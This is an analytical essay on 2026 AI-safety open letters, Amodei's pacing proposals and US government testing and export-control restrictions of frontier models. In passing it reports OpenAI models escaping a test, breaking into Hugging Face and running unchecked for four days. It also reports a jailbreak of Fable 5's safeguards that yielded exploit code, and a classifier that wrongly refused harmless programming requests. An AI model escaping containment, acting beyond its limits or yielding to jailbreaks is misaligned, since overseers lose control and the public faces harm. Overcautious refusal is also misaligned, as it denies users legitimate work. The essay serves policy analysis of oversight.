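The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published two months later, said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". The Center wanted to make such risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of seeming eccentric, and a public list of colleagues with the same worry removes much of that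 fear. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which did not commit them to any action.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right. In a poll released at the same time, about two in three American adults agreed that nobody should create superintelligence before it is proven safe. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signatories hadn't explained how a ban would work. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

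| Statement | Organiser | Request | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | No leading company paused |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | AI scientists, public figures and company heads | No rule that anyone can trace to it |
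| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 50,000 | No ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Company employees, with OpenAI helping on the wording | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI development | 1,134 at launch, over 1,300 within a week | A voluntary accord and steps towards an incident hotline with China |

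Protest groups continued to call for a pause. PauseAI, a volunteer network that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, wants an international halt to frontier training until developers prove it safe. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists its protests, lobbying and public education but no documented policy wins. PauseAI and another campaign group, ControlAI, have also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI. Endorsers from well outside the AI safety field include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious and family organisations.

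By the summer of 2026, senior people at AI companies were making a milder version of the campaigners' argument. They mostly cited the behaviour of their own models, so the campaigners can't easily claim credit.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, the employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall too far behind its competitors, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field together. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

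The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes much of the letter's support to this choice, since people who thought a slowdown premature could still agree that the option should exist. Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had criticised the 2025 statement for its lack of detail, but he signed this letter and wrote that it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down.

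The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, lists 267 of the first 1,134 signatories as anonymous. A few days later, the software developer and blogger Willison gave the total as 1,324.

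Mowshowitz quotes an early count that compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% of the three together. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Nearly half of all signatures came from Anthropic, and hardly any well-known names came from xAI. The list is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers at several rival companies agree, but weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

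A week before the statement's launch, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. The break-in probably brought the statement more signatures and press coverage, but its request follows closely from Anthropic's call.

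Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees usually write open letters to put pressure on their employer, but two employers supported this one, which was meant to put pressure on Washington. One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted it would work there, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff urged the board to bring Altman back. Physicists who signed a letter against nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though physicists had built the weapons.

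A signature is also weak evidence of a company's policy. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft had backed a letter in favour of open-weights models, which would be especially hard to pace because anyone can download and modify them.

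### What signatures can do

Another of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, considered such letters very useful because officials know they can't judge the technical questions, and a credible public signal gives them cover to consider more actions. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026) is a small example. A week after the launch, the New Jersey congressman cited the signatures in a statement calling for mandatory rules on AI. But he also cited the recent break-ins, which might have been enough on their own to persuade him.

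The employees who signed left most of the policy work to others. As the policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out, they did not specify an intervention or supply evidence of the danger that would convince lawmakers. A legislator who fully agreed with them would still need a bill that defined automated AI research, chose somebody to measure it and set a penalty for exceeding the limit. Someone would also have to invent the measuring tools, so their advocacy was also a request for research and standards.

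### From the September calls to Amodei's proposals

Warnings from inside the companies became blunter in early September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

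Days later, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since about the summer, however, AI had been speeding up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

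In his essay, Amodei called for companies to admit outside evaluators, and for democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress and seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

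- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would check a company's safety practices from inside.
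- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safety and security.

Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology.

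Anthropic also acted alone, putting off pretraining its next model from November to January to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, though Anthropic's rivals gain six weeks to catch up. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

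### The government's response

The Trump administration has mostly rejected the idea. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval of models. Sacks also said fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

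On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord made self-regulation the official answer to the summer's safety failures. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it "a start".

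The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This comes closer to the employees' request than anything else the administration has done, because it involves another government. But a hotline would only help the two countries respond to an accident, and wouldn't let either control the speed of development. The administration has also obtained early access to some new models and restricted a few. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures held back individual products but did not slow development across the field.

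State legislators have been more receptive. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may still resist.

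### Verifying a slowdown

Bessent's objection would be weaker if the United States could check whether Chinese companies had slowed down too. American competitors need the same assurance about one another. Nolan reports that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with verifiable limits on both sides.

The verification method closest to being ready is to put inspectors inside the companies. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and points out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such evaluators, but voluntarily and on terms the companies helped set. China has not agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

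Researchers are also looking for ways to check the computation itself. A company could declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results. This is difficult because tiny rounding differences between machines can make an honest company's results fail to match, and a cheating company could blame its own mismatches on rounding. Mowshowitz mentions work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) which found that a model's internal values can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector could then treat any mismatch as suspicious. Rerunning declared work can't reveal an undeclared data centre. Meters built into chips might help with that, but they are years away.

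Limits on automated research would also be hard to verify. A regulator can limit training runs by counting FLOP, but a company automates its research by running finished models, often on the same kind of chips that serve its customers. An inspector would have to distinguish a model writing software for a bank from one writing software to train its successor. Logs and staff interviews could help, so this part of verification probably depends more on inspectors than on hardware.

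### Sincerity and its limits

Many of the signatories seem to mean what they wrote. The 267 who withheld their names gained no public credit for signing, and Coxon gave up a job. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. The signatories also see unreleased models that outsiders can't, so they are better placed to judge how fast AI is improving than whether it will end in catastrophe, since nobody has experience of the systems they fear most.

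Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, asked why the company leaders who signed don't stop if they are so worried. They answer that a company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful rival, and that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. This is a good reason to ask for the government's help, but it doesn't excuse a company from costly steps it can take alone, and Anthropic's delay shows that such steps exist.

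### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, for example by burdening smaller competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan. Anthropic does have a position to protect. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The November essay appeared less than two weeks after those shares began trading.

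The compulsory waiting period fits the charge best. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor and both must wait 60 days, Anthropic stays three months ahead. Large companies can also afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

Other parts of the plan fit poorly with regulatory capture. Companies that want to capture regulation usually ask for a single federal law and protection from lawsuits, and Amodei rejects broad versions of both. He would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states. Those efforts are better evidence of hypocrisy than of capture, because a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would have reason to support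 the audits.

Critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion but not his remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations. The companies' self-interest is a good reason for legislators to write the rules independently, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary.

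### The complaint that the request is too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI, which favours a halt, called Pacing the Frontier decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. He thought the signatories should have asked for the option to stop AI research before it accelerated out of control.

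The signatories' comments are the best evidence for his complaint. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Gao's colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Neither view appears in the text they signed. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares's wording but thinks the word "stop" would have cost the statement many signatures. Both of the Future of Life Institute's earlier letters made stronger demands and no leading AI company endorsed either, which supports Mowshowitz's view.

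Amodei's plan faces a similar objection. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They believe making the risk very small will take many years. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so on Lifland's view a slowdown in the United States alone couldn't last long enough.

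Amodei is more optimistic and argues that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period he proposes would gain only a few months. The rest would have to come from the government's power to block training, and would depend on how often officials were willing to use it.

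## Government testing of new models in the United States

Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. In June 2026, the Trump administration showed that it could already do this without Congress. Ten days after the president signed an order stating that it did not create any licensing of AI models, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide.

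### The American and British testing institutes

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Executive Order 14110 set its compute threshold. It placed the institute inside NIST, the standards agency that wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST develops measurements and voluntary guidance and has no power to regulate AI companies. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

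CAISI tests the models that companies choose to give it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to provide major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. Many of the other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. CAISI can warn a company or other officials about a danger, but it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

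Britain's AI Security Institute also dates from November 2023 and also depends on companies' cooperation, but it belongs directly to a government department rather than to a standards agency. It had two of the models that worried American officials attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. The one-run difference is too small to rank the models, but the test showed that the two companies had reached a similar level.

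### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Within weeks, the Trump administration, which had opposed regulating AI, was preparing to vet new models. A leaked draft of an executive order would have given the government 90 days with new models, but Trump declined to sign it. On 2 June, he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

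*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

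The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to lead this work. The order required them only to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, although NIST's CAISI had been testing models for almost two years.

Unlike the compute thresholds in state and European law, the order's threshold is based on the dangerous ability itself. But the test is classified, so developers can't run it and have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

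Early reactions to the order differed over what it lacked. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

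Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

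The two sides disagree about what the report showed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

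Anthropic later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an incentive to play the problem down, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the results. The government hasn't published a rival analysis. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous this bypass was, though officials may have had other information.

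Commerce eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own testing body, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban, and found both extraordinarily strong.

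*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

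OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the Anthropic models became unavailable. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes stricter terms, under which the government had to approve each customer and the launch was limited to around 20. OpenAI wrote that this should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

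All this happened before the framework existed. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

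On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests the administration still sees advanced AI largely as a national security issue, which probably makes openness less likely.

In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Outsiders still don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner (2026) raised both questions in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The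 second question matters to Britain because its institute helped test Fable 5 before release and has no legal right to do so again.

### How a voluntary framework can work like a licence

A licence is permission required before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. The June order provided for the review but set no penalty; the penalty came from export-control law.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none was as broad as the Anthropic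 order. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, such as an engineer in San Francisco, counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

It is much less clear that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not release technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

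Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access amounts to release. It could also say that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks, which Rozenshtein considers arguable. However, the letter restricted the entire models, not particular answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it banned every foreign national.

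A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. The threat remains despite the uncertainty, because a company has to obey the letter the day it arrives, while a lawsuit takes months.

| Part of a licensing system | What filled it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A test of which models need permission | Classified benchmarks, with the NSA's director deciding |
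| Review before release | Up to 30 days of voluntary access |
| Permission with conditions | Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, and the clearance for GPT-5.6 |
| A penalty for proceeding without permission | Export controls |
| Published criteria | None |
| A route of appeal | None in the order, which creates no rights that a company can enforce |

The threat of a ban works even though a ban may be shorter than a voluntary review. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days, while a review can take up to 30. But a day's withdrawal is more expensive than a day's delay because it cuts off customers who have already built products on the model. Anthropic also didn't know on 12 June whether the withdrawal would last 18 days or a year.

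The arrangement also lacks the main benefit of a licence, the assurance that a company can go ahead once it has permission. Anthropic let the US government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government stopped the model three days after release.

The order disclaims licensing because Congress has never given an agency power to license AI models, and an order claiming to require licences would have invited a lawsuit. The administration had also long opposed licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June events a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. Legally, the contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the disclaimer says only that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, and a later clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. Commerce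 used one of those powers. Still, a company that read the disclaimer as a promise would have had good reason to feel misled.

### What each role contributed

Officials did nearly all the policy work, with help from at least one company. Anthropic says it worked closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies for ten weeks up to the end of June, while those officials developed the approach in the order. Its involvement would therefore have begun in late April, about six weeks before Trump signed the order.

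The order's 30 days of voluntary access closely resembles a proposal Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had made in May. They suggested that companies give CAISI access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. But CAISI had been doing much the same since 2024, so officials may not have got the idea from their article. Officials also departed from the proposal by putting security agencies in charge.

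Research on licensing seems to have had little influence. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, had examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. It warned that computer scientists may propose illegal measures and lawyers may propose technically impossible ones. The June letter had both problems. It rested on a doubtful reading of export law and required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which the company couldn't do. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan served the other party and may be biased, but the letter is hard to explain if officials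 had a plan ready. Forecasts had no visible role either, since officials were reacting to models that already existed.

Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The finding that led to the ban came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and develops its own AI models. Amazon's researchers may have been right to report it, but a testing system shouldn't depend on a company with so many interests in the result.

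No agreed way existed to rate how serious the finding was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor, but officials had no scale in June, and the draft gives them a specific proposal to challenge.

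Advocates mostly acted after the decisions had been made. They sent letters, sued for documents and, in September, formed a coalition of left and right to demand publication. Companies knew only a little more than advocates did. In June, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called for a formal process. Other industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

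### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials had a real reason to hurry, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software could do a lot of damage in the months that ordinary rulemaking takes. "Is informed" letters exist to avoid that delay. Sobhan reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

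The July break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this argument. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026) used it to call for a legal "kill switch", noting that OpenAI's models had operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Any procedure that required a long consultation would have been useless in that time. The incident is weaker support for the June order, because the models escaped while OpenAI was testing them, before a pre-release review would have started.

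The government also has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the government fears most, and a developer could train its model to fail them. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems creates a target for thieves.

### The case against

Both left and right objected to the procedure. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already in use. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the government had no proportionate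 remedy between doing nothing and a shutdown. It might, for instance, have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique, although officials say the company had already refused their request to fix it.

The ban also hurt security, because defenders as well as attackers use these models to find flaws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted a researcher who had seen the Amazon findings and said they involved questions that "normal defenders would ask AI". R Street argued that every model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities, so a government that acts on every vulnerability could shut down any model at any time.

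Favouritism is the most serious worry because secrecy makes it almost impossible to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to a powerful model, or that holds back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

The evidence on whether the administration singled out Anthropic is mixed. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June ban. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, which suggests that it was worried about capabilities as well as about one company. It gave Anthropic an order but made a request of OpenAI, perhaps because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and was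 ready to agree.

Secrecy also unintentionally favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Those developers arguably need it most, because they have to know the rules before they release a model. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

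The administration has kept much more information secret than the case for secrecy justifies. The NSA could keep its hacking tasks classified while the White House published who decides, how long a review can last, what a company must do to pass and how it can challenge a refusal, because none of those published details would help an attacker.

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Until Congress acts, Commerce can send another letter at any time,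 and the company receiving it will have no published standard to cite in arguing that its model is safe enough.
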